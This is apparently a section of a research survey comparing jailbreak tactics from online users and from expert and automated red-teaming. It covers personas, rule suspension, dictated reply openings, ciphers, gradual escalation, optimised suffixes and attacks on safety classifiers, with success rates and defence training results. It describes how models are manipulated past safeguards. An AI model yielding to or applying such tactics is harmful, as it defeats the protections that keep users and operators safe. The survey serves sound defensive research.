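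The two main collections of expert red-team prompts differ greatly in size and source. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, 48 master's students each spent two hours attacking Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English text. Working mostly in Italian, they attempted nine tasks, such as getting the model to show gender bias or reveal a hidden word. The team labelled the resulting 1,364 dialogues by hand, using seven families of tactic. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* has 28 jailbreaks. Its catalogue attributes 20 to Anthropic's bounty or red-teaming organisations, seven to papers and one to a public post on X.

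### Where each family occurs

In the table below, "common" means that at least a tenth of a study's prompts used the tactic, that it is one of the study's main groups or themes, or that a program is designed to use it. "Rare" means that fewer than a tenth of the prompts used it. "Listed" means that a study includes the tactic but gives no usable count. "Not found" means that somebody checked a suitable collection for the tactic and found no examples. "Not looked for" means that nobody checked for the tactic in these studies, or that the methods used would have missed it or merged it with another.

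| Tactic family | Community-shared prompts | Logged user prompts | Expert red-team prompts | Automated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personas and fiction | Common: Yu and colleagues | Common: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Common: *Guarding the Guardrails* | Common: *AutoDAN* |
| Suspending the rules | Common: Shen and colleagues | Common: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Common: *Guarding the Guardrails* | Common: *AutoDAN* |
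| Claiming a good purpose | Listed: Yu and colleagues | Listed: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Common: *Guarding the Guardrails* | Listed: *Adversarial Déjà Vu* |
| Dictating how the reply starts | Listed: Yu and colleagues | Listed: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Rare: *Guarding the Guardrails* | Common: *WildTeaming at Scale* |
| Humour | Listed: Yu and colleagues | Listed: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Listed: *Guarding the Guardrails* | Not looked for |
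| Blame or threats for refusing | Not looked for | Listed: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Listed: *Guarding the Guardrails* | Not looked for |
| Token-penalty games | Not looked for | Not looked for | Not looked for | Not looked for |
| Content warnings | Not found: Jin and colleagues | Listed: Jin and colleagues | Not looked for | Not looked for |
| Erotic role-play | Listed: Jin and colleagues | Common: *WildTeaming at Scale* | Not looked for | Not looked for |
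| Gradual escalation | Listed: *Summon a Demon and Bind it* | Listed: Jin and colleagues | Listed: *Guarding the Guardrails* | Common: Song and colleagues |
| Ciphers | Listed: *Summon a Demon and Bind it* | Not looked for | Common: *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* | Listed: *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* |
| Low-resource languages | Not looked for | Not looked for | Listed: *Guarding the Guardrails* | Not looked for |
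| Optimised strings | Not looked for | Not looked for | Rare: *Guarding the Guardrails* | Common: Zou and colleagues |
| Text aimed at a separate filter | Not looked for | Not looked for | Common: *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* | Listed: *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* |

The interviewees' techniques are in the first column because the study recruited people who published jailbreaks online, although some also worked on professional red teams.

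Of the 56 cells, 19 are "not looked for" and only one is "not found", so most claims that a tactic belongs to one source depend on gaps in the research. The last column has several gaps because *WildTeaming at Scale* labelled the prompts of PAIR, TAP and PAP but published only totals, without a breakdown by tactic.

Language models also miss many tactics when they label dialogues. *Guarding the Guardrails* tested GPT-5 by asking it to name the techniques in 91 successful dialogues. On average, it found 22% of the families that human annotators had marked, and 26% when it was given the taxonomy. The annotators often gave a dialogue several labels, so finding them all is hard. But most of the labels for the chat logs came from GPT-4, an older model, so a tactic could easily be in the logs without appearing in anyone's list.

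### Personas, suspended rules and dictated openings

Personas and fiction are the tactic family that most clearly appears in both sources. They appeared in 696 of the students' 1,364 dialogues (51%). The family that includes cancelling earlier instructions and forbidding refusals appeared in 624 (46%). The two overlap because most dialogues combined techniques. In the chat logs, *WildTeaming at Scale* found that the most common themes include role-play, fictional characters, breaking rules and denying that ethical limits apply.

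People who write jailbreaks for bounties also use personas. Seven of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* include one, and five of the seven combine it with a cipher. One of these gives the model the role of an amoral assistant in the style of DAN.

Some of this overlap comes from copying. A professional red-teamer said in an interview that their team started with a framework from academic research, then built new tools for systems that produce text by doing "what literally every Twitter user has been doing". Other interviewees described a loose network of people who adapted one another's ideas in group chats and were careful to credit the inventors.

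Nearly all of WildTeaming's 35 seed tactics, including its excuses, distracting instructions and unusual formats, closely match tactics in the taxonomy of *Guarding the Guardrails*. But the taxonomy draws on earlier classifications, including the one Yu and colleagues made from community-shared prompts, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks. The students' dialogues are better evidence because they show that recruited attackers used many of these tactics.

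Dictating how the reply starts is less well known than role-play but at least as widespread. For example, a reader using the publisher's chatbot might ask for an answer that begins "In the final chapter". Yu and colleagues found this pattern in community-shared prompts and called it text continuation. It is also one of WildTeaming's seed tactics, and WildTeaming's attack program normally includes it in every prompt. The students used a similar technique in about 61 dialogues and succeeded in 19.

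A user who dictates an agreeable opening is also trying to achieve in words what GCG does with its suffixes. The two tactics are related if a family is defined by how its tactics work. But they look so different on the page that a filter built to catch one could easily miss the other, so it makes sense to track them separately.

### Candidates that only users might use

Hiding harm in humour is probably not unique to chat logs, although *WildTeaming at Scale* presents the tactic as previously undocumented. Yu and colleagues found joking pretexts in community-shared prompts, and the taxonomy in *Guarding the Guardrails* covers jokes under fictional framing. Telling a model that a request is a joke does differ a little from writing the request as one.

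Blaming the model for refusing isn't much more distinctive. The same taxonomy has a category for coercive persuasion, which includes warning the model that refusing will have bad consequences. One technique from the interviews is to describe an emergency in which someone will be hurt unless the model helps. A reader who tells the publisher's chatbot that its refusal will ruin her book club is using a similar tactic with lower stakes.

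In a token-penalty game, the prompt gives the model a stock of points and takes some away whenever it refuses. None of these studies counts such games separately, but they record both games and threats in both community prompts and researchers' attacks. Turning the conversation into a game is one of WildTeaming's seed tactics, and the students' taxonomy includes game scenarios and coercion. Some researcher has probably combined the two, but the claim that only users do so remains untested.

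Content warnings are a stronger candidate. One of the experts who tried the tool built by Jin and colleagues selected the 399 English conversations with GPT-4 in LMSYS-Chat-1M that the moderation tool had flagged. A small cluster stood out because it was far from any of the community-shared prompts. Of its 28 conversations, 25 had at least one flagged reply, and many of their messages began the same way. In the conversation the expert opened, the user asked the model to write a content warning and then described a sexual scene.

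The expert found no match for this device among the 666 community-shared prompts, the only "not found" in the table. This fits the idea that people brought the habit from writing fiction online. The finding is narrow, though, because the reference collection was an early version of JailbreakHub with less than half its final number of jailbreak prompts. The repeated openings also suggest that a few people, perhaps only one, wrote most of the cluster.

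The tactic was also not entirely new to researchers. The expert found the same prompt in the paper that introduced LMSYS-Chat-1M and noticed that it resembled prefix injection, the researchers' name for dictating how a reply starts. In the 2023 data, content warnings as a specific device still appear only in users' prompts, but they look more like a variant of a shared family than a family of their own. Even the specific device may no longer be exclusive to users, since WildTeaming's program draws its tactics from the same pool in which the team found content warnings.

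Long erotic role-play is typical of the logs. Assigning the model a sexual character is one of the larger clusters in *WildTeaming at Scale*, and both cases that Jin and colleagues describe in detail are sexual. The tactic also appears outside private conversations. The community-shared prompt closest to the content-warning prompt also asked ChatGPT to play a character in a sexual setting.

The comparison with researchers is harder because none of the students' nine tasks asked for sexual content, and the companies' current bounties are about biology. Recruited attackers had no reason to write erotic scenes, so the lack of such scenes is weak evidence about which tactics they know. The two groups differ here mainly in what they request, since the role-play around the request is the most widely shared tactic.

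The length of these conversations may matter more than their subject. In the content-warning case, the model's replies were flagged from the sixth turn onwards, although the user's message in that turn wasn't. By then the story so far was shaping the model's replies, and a tester who read only the sixth message might see nothing wrong with it. In most conversations in the cluster, a larger share of the model's replies was flagged than of the user's messages.

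### Candidates that only researchers might use

That pattern resembles gradual escalation, which researchers have turned into a deliberate method. The attacker starts with harmless messages and moves towards the forbidden request in small steps. In the student challenge, 36 dialogues used only this technique, and 12 of them succeeded. Its family, which also includes false premises and long lists of bad examples, had the highest success rate of the seven families, at 17.2%.

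*Summon a Demon and Bind it* notes that community members were planning such conversations before researchers described the approach as the foot-in-the-door technique. One interviewee tried to get a model to describe turning the world into paper clips, a well-known thought experiment about AI. He began by asking how to own more paper clips. The model suggested building a factory, so he asked about a thousand tons, then a million, until it described converting all the matter on Earth.

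Chat logs provide limited evidence of planning. Another expert used the tool that Jin and colleagues built to search WildChat for jailbreaks that took more than one turn. He kept conversations in which the first message was flagged, the first reply was short and contained a word typical of refusals, and a later reply was flagged. He found 503, at most about one in a thousand of the conversations then in the log.

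In one conversation, a user sent a persona prompt, got a refusal, and sent exactly the same prompt again, this time successfully. The user returned to the prompt in the eleventh turn. In another conversation, the user reminded the model to stay in character whenever it began to refuse. Both users were persistent, which takes much less planning than escalation. Interviewees described something similar: pressing the button that regenerates a reply. Researchers also retry prompts, but they usually record this as the number of tries and don't think of it as a tactic.

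The expert's search couldn't have found the most careful escalation because it required a suspicious first message and a refusal. Someone who escalates well begins with an innocent question and may never be refused. WildTeaming's single-turn filter excludes both kinds of conversation. Planned escalation therefore isn't exclusive to researchers, but we can't tell from these studies how often ordinary users do it.

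Ciphers are much more common in one of the two expert collections than in the other. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* use one, ranging from Morse code to ciphers the writer invented. Only five of the 19 come from papers. Bounty participants and red-teaming organisations supplied the other 14, which make up 70% of the jailbreaks they contributed. In the student challenge, encoding of any kind appeared in only 139 dialogues, or 10%, and that count also includes misspellings, paraphrases and instructions hidden in code.

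Encoding had the lowest success rate of the students' seven families, at 9.4%, compared with 6.4% for requests that used no technique. However, that ranking is based on only 13 encoding successes, and eight more would have brought the family level with impersonation and fiction. The team also put ready-made optimised strings in a separate category, although its taxonomy lists such triggers under encoding. These strings succeeded in 12 of 51 dialogues, and including them would raise encoding's rate to about 13%, in the middle of the list.

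At least one interviewee was using two standard encodings, Base64 and ROT13, to get round restrictions, about six months before the first of the papers that *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* credits for its published ciphers. The claim that only researchers use ciphers is false if he counts as a member of the online community. However, he and the interviewee with the paper clips both have doctorates. They may not be AI researchers, but their cases are weaker evidence about amateurs than they first appear.

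The logs contain a simpler technique related to ciphers, in which users replace sensitive words with code names. WildTeaming's seed tactics include it, and "coded language" is among the most common themes in the mined tactics. For example, a reader could tell the publisher's chatbot that "the blue box" means the last chapter, then ask what is in the blue box. A small model can follow this message because most of it is plain text, whereas WildTeaming's filter may have removed messages written entirely in cipher.

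Translation into low-resource languages (those with little training text) is difficult to attribute to either researchers or online communities. Researchers do it systematically. For one dataset described in *Guarding the Guardrails*, a team translated English prompts by hand into nine languages. But this pattern is visible only across the whole dataset. A single message in Swahili could come from an attacker or an ordinary Swahili speaker, and it is seldom possible to tell which from a log.

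Users do experiment with languages. One pattern that Yu and colleagues found is asking the model to answer in a particular language, and an interviewee used translation as a distraction. Neither shows that users choose a language because the model's safety training covers it badly. Automatic filters also work less well in such languages, so the moderation tools that researchers use to select suspicious messages would probably miss many examples. Only researchers may be targeting poorly covered languages systematically, but nobody has tested this properly.

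Optimised strings are the best candidate for a tactic that only researchers use. No interviewee described running a numerical search, but the interviews took place about six months before Zou and colleagues published GCG, and the study deliberately focused on manual methods. Yu and colleagues considered only prompts that read like natural text, so they would have excluded any optimised suffixes on the forums. The closest technique in the interviews exploits how models split text into tokens.

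Using such a string is much easier than finding one. The students borrowed published ones, and anyone with a chatbot account could do the same. The remaining claim is therefore only about who produces these strings. Searching the logs for known suffixes could partly show whether ordinary users paste them into chatbots.

Text aimed at a separate filter, such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, may also appear in only one source. Three of the 28 jailbreaks are designed to make the filter misread the conversation, for instance by imitating the structure of the filter's instructions. A fourth, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, is an automated search for a string that gets past the filter when placed before the request. None of the user studies reports text of this kind.

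Interviewed users already imitated the structure around the text by inserting markers that made a model treat the rest of their message as a new instruction, but they were targeting the model itself rather than a classifier. Anthropic published its classifiers in 2025, after the main user collections end, so users in those collections had no reason to attack them. For now this looks like a real difference between users and researchers, but newer logs could easily contain user attacks of this kind on classifiers.

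Many of the other differences are matters of degree. Users give a model a few bad examples to imitate, and researchers have extended this to very long lists. Users assign code names to words, while bounty hunters encode whole messages. Repeating a failed prompt and planning a conversation ten messages ahead both exploit the model's inconsistency across turns. A test that includes only the milder version of each tactic would match the user data better, but it could leave a model's resistance to the stronger version unmeasured.

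### Why the mix of tactics differs

Motive explains part of the difference. Most interviewees broke models out of curiosity or for fun, and some hoped for attention online. One tried to write a fight scene between two fictional characters, but they ended up hugging, which he enjoyed more. Jokes and strange personas suit people like him because the results are entertaining to read and share.

Ciphers are a poor fit for that kind of use. Six of the 19 also ask the model to disguise its reply, which the attacker then has to decode. The extra work is reasonable for someone hoping to win thousands of dollars, but a person co-writing a story wants to enjoy reading the text and would have to decode every paragraph first.

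Effort also affects which tactics people use. Apart from the professionals, most interviewees estimated spending between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attack, or up to a day if they planned to write about it. The students had two hours. Role-play takes a few minutes to write and needs no special knowledge, so it unsurprisingly dominates in both groups. Bounty participants can spend far longer and have prize money as an incentive.

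Access used to explain why only researchers made optimised strings, since GCG requires access to the model's internal workings. It explains less now, because Boundary Point Jailbreaking works without seeing inside the filter, and a single run against Anthropic's deployed classifiers produced 135 strings. The method still requires a program, many queries and some knowledge of how to run the search, so skill and cost remain serious obstacles for a casual user.

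The defence is probably the most important factor in whether attackers use ciphers. Someone attacking a model behind Constitutional Classifiers has reason to make both the request and the reply unreadable to the classifiers. The students attacked a model whose instructions forbade certain answers, and the paper mentions no separate filter. With no filter to evade, a cipher mainly made the request harder for the model to understand. This would explain why the two groups of recruited attackers used ciphers at such different rates.

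However, 19 out of 28 isn't a reliable measure of how often experts use ciphers. The researchers chose the jailbreaks to cover a broad range of techniques, so the collection could include many ciphers simply because each one is distinct. The 28 jailbreaks show what experienced people tried against a strong defence, but most of them fail against Anthropic's current classifiers.

A cipher is also useless if the model can't read it. Minerva-7B is a small model, and even some larger ones decode ciphers poorly. In transcripts of three Claude models answering difficult science questions, successful decoding correlated strongly with correct answers (r = 0.79). Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three, could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't.

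Across all 28 jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its benchmark performance, compared with 7.7% for Opus 4.6 when it had the most time to think. Elaborate ciphers therefore reduce performance less as models improve. The users in WildChat's million-conversation release had only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A user who tried an elaborate cipher on those models might have got nonsense back and returned to role-play, but might keep using the cipher with a model that can decode it.

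## Which source breaks models more often

Users and researchers can use the same tactic with different success. Success rates from separate studies can't show which group breaks models more often, since PAIR's success rate on Vicuna alone ranged from 19% to 94%.

Few studies have tested both kinds of prompt under the same conditions, and most of those used models from 2023 and 2024. On several of those models, a popular template from online users succeeded more often than researchers' well-known attack programs, but it failed completely on Llama 3, where the programs still worked.

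### Community templates in 2023

Success rates can differ by a factor of three even among studies that test only users' templates. Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of JailbreakHub's eleven largest groups: the earliest, the latest, the most central and two at random. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions on each of 13 topics restricted by OpenAI's policy, then put every question into every prompt five times, for 107,250 queries per model. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered 68.5% of them. The best prompt worked 99.8% of the time, and 15 of the 55 worked more than 95% of the time.

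However, the same model answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak. Some of the questions were hardly dangerous, such as how to arrange a will to reduce inheritance tax. On political lobbying, the templates lowered the answer rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. One template gave the model a sexual persona, and in that role it declined to write campaign emails because they weren't part of its job. The templates' effect is much clearer on fraud, where the answer rate rose from 0.7% to 63.2%.

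*MASTERKEY* (2023) reported far lower success rates. Deng, Liu and colleagues collected 85 templates from JailbreakChat and earlier research and tested them on four topics that every service in their study banned: illegal acts, harmful or abusive content, privacy violations and adult content. They read the replies themselves. The templates succeeded 21.12% of the time on GPT-3.5, 7.13% on GPT-4, 0.40% on Google's Bard and 0.63% on Microsoft's Bing Chat.

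The choice of topics explains little of the gap on GPT-3.5. The four closest topics in Shen and colleagues' test still average 64%. On illegal activity, where their model answered only 5% of the plain questions, the templates scored 52%, compared with 22% for Deng and colleagues. Shen and colleagues' focus on large groups also explains little of the gap, since 129 prompts from smaller groups averaged 64.4%.

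Errors in judging the replies explain more of the gap. Shen and colleagues used a small language model, ChatGLM, as the judge, and it agreed with people on about 90% of 400 replies. Its published error rates imply that it counted roughly 14% of failed attacks as successes and missed about 8% of real successes. Those error rates would turn a true success rate of 22% into a measured 31%, which accounts for about a third of the gap on illegal activity.

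The rest of the difference may come from how the questions were worded and what each team attacked. Shen and colleagues sent their queries to fixed versions of OpenAI's models, while Deng and colleagues tested the chatbot services, which OpenAI could update or add filters to.

Deng and colleagues' figures are also inconsistent. Five questions, 85 templates and ten rounds should give 4,250 attempts for each service and topic, but their percentages imply only 1,700. If the counts of successes are right and there were 4,250 attempts, the GPT-3.5 rate is 8.4%. The large difference between GPT-3.5 and the other companies' chatbots would remain.

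That difference shows how badly the templates transferred. Users had written most of them for ChatGPT, and replacing "ChatGPT" with "Bard" didn't make them work on Bard. Deng and colleagues inferred from response times that Bard and Bing Chat checked their answers for forbidden material while generating them. A template that only gets the model to answer doesn't bypass that check.

### Templates and programs on the same questions

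The broadest direct comparison is by Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*. They tested 17 methods on eight models, using 160 questions and GPT-4 as the judge. The methods included the three most upvoted templates on JailbreakChat. The table gives the success rates for AIM, the best of these templates, and for two programs.

| Model | No attack | AIM | PAIR | Random search with a template |
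|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 52% | 99% | 76% | 100% |
| ChatGLM3 | 38% | 93% | 54% | 93% |
| Llama 2 | 31% | 13% | 48% | 88% |
| Llama 3 | 39% | 0% | 46% | 88% |
| Llama 3.1 | 39% | 0% | 41% | 55% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44% | 99% | 62% | 100% |
| GPT-4 | 38% | 62% | 80% | 74% |
| PaLM 2 | 47% | 88% | 78% | 85% |

AIM beat PAIR on four of the eight models, but on all three Llama models it did worse than asking the questions plainly. Llama 3 answered 39% of the plain questions and none when they were put inside AIM. It had probably learned to refuse any request in this kind of template. PAIR did better than AIM on the Llama models, although on Llama 3.1 it was only two points above the plain questions.

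AIM scored an average of 57% across all eight models. The other two templates each averaged 41%, the same as plain questions. Researchers' methods ranged from 12% for encoding the question in Base64 to 85% for the random search. The researchers' methods therefore differed from each other much more than a typical program differed from the best template.

The averages can also mislead because they cover different sets of models. AIM and GCG both average 57%, but GCG's average covers only the five open models. On those five, AIM averages 41%, 16 points lower than GCG.

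The 160 questions, which Chouldechova and colleagues later reused and criticised, are another weakness. In six of the 16 categories, models answered less often under the average attack than with no attack. For example, they answered 94% of the plain questions about disclosing the use of AI, but only 64% when attacked. On hate and harassment, attacks raised the answer rate from 6% to 38%. Removing the categories that models usually answer without an attack could change the ranking of the methods, since an attack is unnecessary for a question the model would have answered anyway.

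Attack programs also take longer to run. Chu and colleagues needed an average of 701 minutes to run PAIR on the full set of questions and 2,162 minutes to run GCG. They treated the time for templates as zero. These times depend on hardware and network traffic, but someone with little time and only a chatbot account would get further with a template.

In *AutoRedTeamer*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested somewhat newer models on requests from HarmBench. Their program reads research papers, turns promising attacks into code and learns which combinations work. They compared it with several other programs and with templates from Pliny the Prompter, a pseudonymous jailbreaker who posts prompts online.

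| Model | Pliny's templates | PAIR | TAP | AutoDAN-Turbo | AutoRedTeamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 60% | 60% | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 53% | 66% | 76% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 91% | 81% | 88% | 96% | 96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 4% | 5% | 2% | 28% |

Pliny's templates beat PAIR and TAP on every model except GPT-4o. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the hardest target, they succeeded about three times as often as TAP, which used over 700 calls to language models for each test case. Only AutoRedTeamer did better there. The paper claims that AutoRedTeamer had the highest success rate on every model, but in its results AutoDAN-Turbo did better on GPT-4o and tied on Mixtral.

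The results show that public, handwritten text could still outperform established programs on a well-guarded model from 2024. This success can't easily be credited to ordinary users, because Pliny is far more practised than the typical person who posts one prompt on Reddit and could reasonably count as an expert who publishes.

### Users' material in the hands of a program

A program can also improve users' prompts. MasterKey rewrites the same 85 templates ten times each. Deng and colleagues measured success per query, so trying more versions of a prompt on each question didn't inflate the rate. The average success rate rose from 21% to 44% on GPT-3.5 and from 7% to 14% on GPT-4. On Bard and Bing Chat, it rose from under 1% to about 14%.

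MasterKey rewrites jailbreak prompts using a version of Vicuna that the team trained on such prompts and rewarded for successful ones. Without that training, Vicuna's rewrites worked only about 3% of the time on GPT-3.5, much less often than the original prompts. Vicuna sometimes misunderstood the task and printed a placeholder instead of a new prompt. GPT-4 did better, at 33%.

MasterKey's results on Bard and Bing Chat are only partly due to users, because the training data included a prompt that the researchers had designed after working out how those services filtered their answers. The final attacks combine users' wording with the researchers' knowledge of the defence.

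*WildTeaming at Scale* took individual tactics from chat logs, rather than whole templates, and compared the resulting program, WildTeaming, with PAIR on 159 HarmBench requests. The two were almost equal at finding one successful attack per request, differing by two requests on each model. On Vicuna, PAIR succeeded on 94.3% of requests and WildTeaming on 93.1%. On GPT-4, WildTeaming succeeded on 79.9% and PAIR on 78.6%.

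WildTeaming scored much higher than PAIR on Vicuna (88.1% against 59.5%) when success was averaged over finding one to five distinct attacks. The gap was smaller on GPT-4 (60.1% against 44.9%) and smallest on GPT-3.5 (65.8% against 61.2%).

This seems to be good evidence for users' tactics, although WildTeaming also differs from PAIR in other ways. The team tested two of these differences on a separate set of requests: WildTeaming's filters for weak prompts and its fixed tactic of dictating how the reply begins. The full program scored 86.8% and PAIR scored 56.1%. Removing only the filters lowered WildTeaming's score to 83.4%, and removing only the fixed tactic lowered it to 80.5%, so neither feature accounts for most of the gap.

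The remaining advantage could come from the users' tactics or from the way WildTeaming picks them. WildTeaming draws a fresh selection for each attempt, while PAIR keeps revising what it has already written, so WildTeaming's prompts will vary more. Giving WildTeaming tactics from research papers instead would separate the two explanations. If it did just as well, the advantage would come from its method of combining tactics rather than from the users' tactics.

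### Expert people and programs

*The Attacker Moves Second* rates human attackers more highly against automated ones than most work on automated attacks does. It describes existing attack programs as slow, expensive and routinely outperformed by experts. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, its own search program succeeded 69% of the time, while participants in its online competition collectively succeeded 100% of the time.

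The 100% score is collective, so most of the competition's 500-plus participants could have failed while the group still achieved it. If 500 people each had an independent 1% chance of breaking a defence, at least one would succeed 99.3% of the time. A chance of about 0.23% each would match the program's 69%. These figures are only illustrative, because not everyone will have tried every scenario.

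Programs can make far more attempts than a person. Against some filters, the search also received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, while people succeeded with limited information and feedback. Because the participants were such a mixed group, the result doesn't measure what a single skilled person can do. The paper concludes that people remain a valuable complement to programs, which can't yet find every weakness by themselves.

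The human results also come from tests on AI agents. Participants produced 265 successful attacks against one defence, 178 against another and 69 against MELON, all of them prompt injections. Without the number of attempts, these counts can't be converted into success rates. For two defences against ordinary jailbreaks, a safety instruction called RPO and a training method called Circuit Breakers, the team used programs, which succeeded up to 98% and 100% of the time respectively. A company worried about a person asking its chatbot for forbidden information therefore can't assume that people would have beaten the programs there too.

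*AI Security Leaderboard* isolates the effect of human judgement better, by comparing a random search for combinations of tactics with a search guided by expert knowledge. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area of misuse. On the two models where either search found universal jailbreaks, the expert-guided search found roughly ten times as many as the random one. The jailbreaks from the expert-guided search were also more likely to work in several areas.

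Most of the tactics came from public sources, so the experts' advantage was largely in knowing which ones to combine. A novice who copied the same tactics from forums might do little better than the random search. The experts' advantage disappeared on stronger models. Neither the experts nor the random search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

### How tries and judges change the ranking

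The number of tries can determine which source looks stronger. Chu and colleagues allowed programs such as PAIR up to 50 revisions per question, while each template got one attempt. A real user whose first template fails can paste in another. On GPT-4, the three templates scored 62%, 51% and 8%. If their successes were independent, trying all three would work on about 83% of questions, slightly more than PAIR's 80%. The true figure is probably lower, because the templates tend to fail on the same questions. On Llama 3, where the templates scored 0%, 2% and 0%, trying all three would hardly have helped.

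One of the 17 methods got even more tries at each question. It leaves the question unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model writes. Chu and colleagues collected 50 replies to each question and counted the attack as a success if any reply was harmful. The method's average success rate of 68% therefore isn't comparable with AIM's 57%, which came from one reply per question.

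Choosing which prompts to report has a similar effect. On GPT-3.5, the average template in Shen and colleagues' test scored 68.5% and the best scored 99.8%. Each template had 1,950 tries, so luck explains very little of that difference. The best figure applies to an attacker who knows which template to use, and the average is closer to what someone would get by picking a popular one at random. A comparison is misleading if it uses the best result for one source and the average for the other.

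Judges can favour either source. Some community templates tell the model to invent an answer if it doesn't have one. If a judge checks only whether the publisher's chatbot described an ending, a made-up ending counts as a success. Shen and colleagues asked their judge only whether the reply answered the question. One reply they quote, to a question about joint pain, swears at the patient and suggests painkillers or amputation. That is arguably an answer, but a user could get equally useless advice without a jailbreak.

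Programs have a different advantage, because many of them search for whatever the judge scores highly. *The Attacker Moves Second* warns that automatic judges are models too and that attacks can exploit their mistakes, so its team checked every successful attack by hand.

Stricter instructions reduce some of these errors. Chu and colleagues instructed their judge to confirm that a reply did more than repeat or translate the question, gave the attacker the requested information, and contained some of the requested content. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 94.84% of 640 replies. That agreement is respectable, but stricter instructions can't correct for questions that were harmless in the first place.

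### Results on models from 2026

Researchers' attacks succeed much less often on current models. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if at least four of five judges find the reply harmful. PAP, the persuasion method, succeeded on 3.00% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Claude Fable 5 and 7.63% against Claude Fable 5.1.

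These rates look small partly because they count single attempts. If ten attempts at a request were independent, a rate of 7.63% would give a 55% chance of at least one success, and a rate of 0.42% would give about 4%. The real chances depend on whether successes are spread evenly or concentrated on a few easy requests. The strict panel also makes the rates lower than they would be in studies that rely on one judge.

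The best attack varied with the model. Attacks that adapt to the target's replies did best against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Against Fable 5.1, single-message persuasion came within a percentage point of TAP's much longer search. A tester who had seen only the first two models would have underrated single-message persuasion.

Fixed rewrites did worst in the study, with a success rate near zero on both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The study used six "decorators" from a collection called h4rm3l, each of which changes a request in a set way regardless of the model's reply. Community templates don't adapt to replies either, so they might do equally badly, but decorators aren't forum prompts, and the result doesn't show how recent forum prompts would perform.

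Experts also write fixed jailbreaks. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, mostly written by experts, are all templates, some with an added cipher, and none needs a language model to write it. Someone with access to these prompts could run them and recent forum templates on the same current model, with the same requests and number of tries, to measure how much of the experts' advantage remains when neither side can adapt.

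## Whether defences built on one source hold against the other

If users and researchers use the same tactics, a defence trained on one group's prompts should also work on the other's, and on prompts that either group writes later. It should fail on any tactics that only the other group uses.

When a defence fails on prompts from another source, the tactic may be new, or only the wording may be. This makes a failure harder to interpret than a success. Suppose the publisher trains its chatbot to refuse prompts that cast it as a forgetful librarian. The chatbot might learn to resist role-play in general, or only to refuse prompts that mention librarians. In the second case, a prompt that casts it as a forgetful bookseller will still get it to reveal the novel's ending, although the tactic is the same.

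### Training a model on users' tactics

*WildTeaming at Scale* built WildJailbreak, a safety-training dataset, from tactics in chat logs. The dataset contains 50,050 plain harmful requests, 50,050 harmless ones that resemble them (such as a question about getting rid of bacteria in raw sushi), 82,728 jailbreak prompts, and 78,706 harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. For the publisher's chatbot, a harmless request in that style might set up the whole librarian role-play and then ask how many pages the novel has.

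Each jailbreak prompt comes with the refusal written for the plain version of its request, which teaches the model to treat both versions alike. The harmless prompts come with helpful answers, so the model can't do well in training by refusing everything that looks like a jailbreak.

The team trained the 7B version of Llama 2 on 300,000 general examples with the refusals removed, plus 200,000 examples from WildJailbreak, 50,000 of each of four kinds. They also trained versions without some of those kinds. The table shows how often each version gave a harmful answer and how often it refused harmless prompts written like jailbreaks.

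| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests | DAN templates | WildJailbreak's test attacks | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 66.0% | 71.0% | 0.8% |
| Older public safety data | 66.0% | 27.3% | 67.7% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 14.0% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Plain requests only, harmful and harmless | 1.9% | 43.7% | 57.5% | 1.2% |
| Jailbreak style only, harmful and harmless | 20.8% | 16.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
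| Jailbreak style only, harmful | 32.1% | 44.3% | 1.0% | 54.8% |

The 1.7% attack success rate in the third row is the least informative result, because the same program wrote the training prompts and the test attacks. The DAN templates are a better test, since they come from the forum posts that Shen and colleagues collected. The success rate of attacks using those templates fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. But people often pasted forum templates into WildChat, so the mined tactics probably include many of DAN's.

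Transfer in the opposite direction was poor. Training on the older public data barely helped against WildJailbreak's attacks. Even against DAN templates, it worked less well than training on WildJailbreak, although the older data included material from the DAN collection. These results may be due more to the quality of the data than to forum prompts. Much of the data consisted of pairs of answers in which people had marked the better one, and the team suspects that the better answer often wasn't good enough to imitate.

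The last two rows matter most for the librarian problem. A model trained only on harmful jailbreak prompts resisted 99% of WildJailbreak's attacks, but it refused over half the harmless prompts in the same style, and DAN templates still worked on it 44.3% of the time. Adding harmless examples to the training data cut the DAN success rate to 16.0%. The model trained on both kinds probably saw more examples in total, which could account for some of the improvement. More likely, most of it came from the harmless examples stopping the model from relying on style, so that it had to find the request inside the prompt.

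The only other outside test was JailbreakTrigger, a set of simple template attacks from the TrustLLM benchmark. The refusal rate rose from 60.0% without safety data to 86.8% with all four kinds. Training on plain requests alone raised it to 79.8%, so most of the gain didn't depend on users' tactics. The paper's main results include no attacks from PAIR or GCG, so it's unclear whether a model trained on users' tactics resists the best-known attack programs.

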